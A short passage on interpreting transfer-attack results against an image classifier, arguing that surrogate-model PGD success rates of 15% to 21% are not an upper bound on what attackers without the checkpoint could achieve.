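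A defensible summary is that three surrogates trained without the checkpoint fooled the victim on 15% to 21% of photographs, with one PGD attempt per photograph at a budget of 8/255. This doesn't show that attackers without the checkpoint succeed at most 21% of the time, because 21% is only the highest of three measured rates and a fourth surrogate could plausibly reach 33%. An attacker with three attempts per sign would already succeed 31% of the time, and a stronger attack than PGD might do better still.
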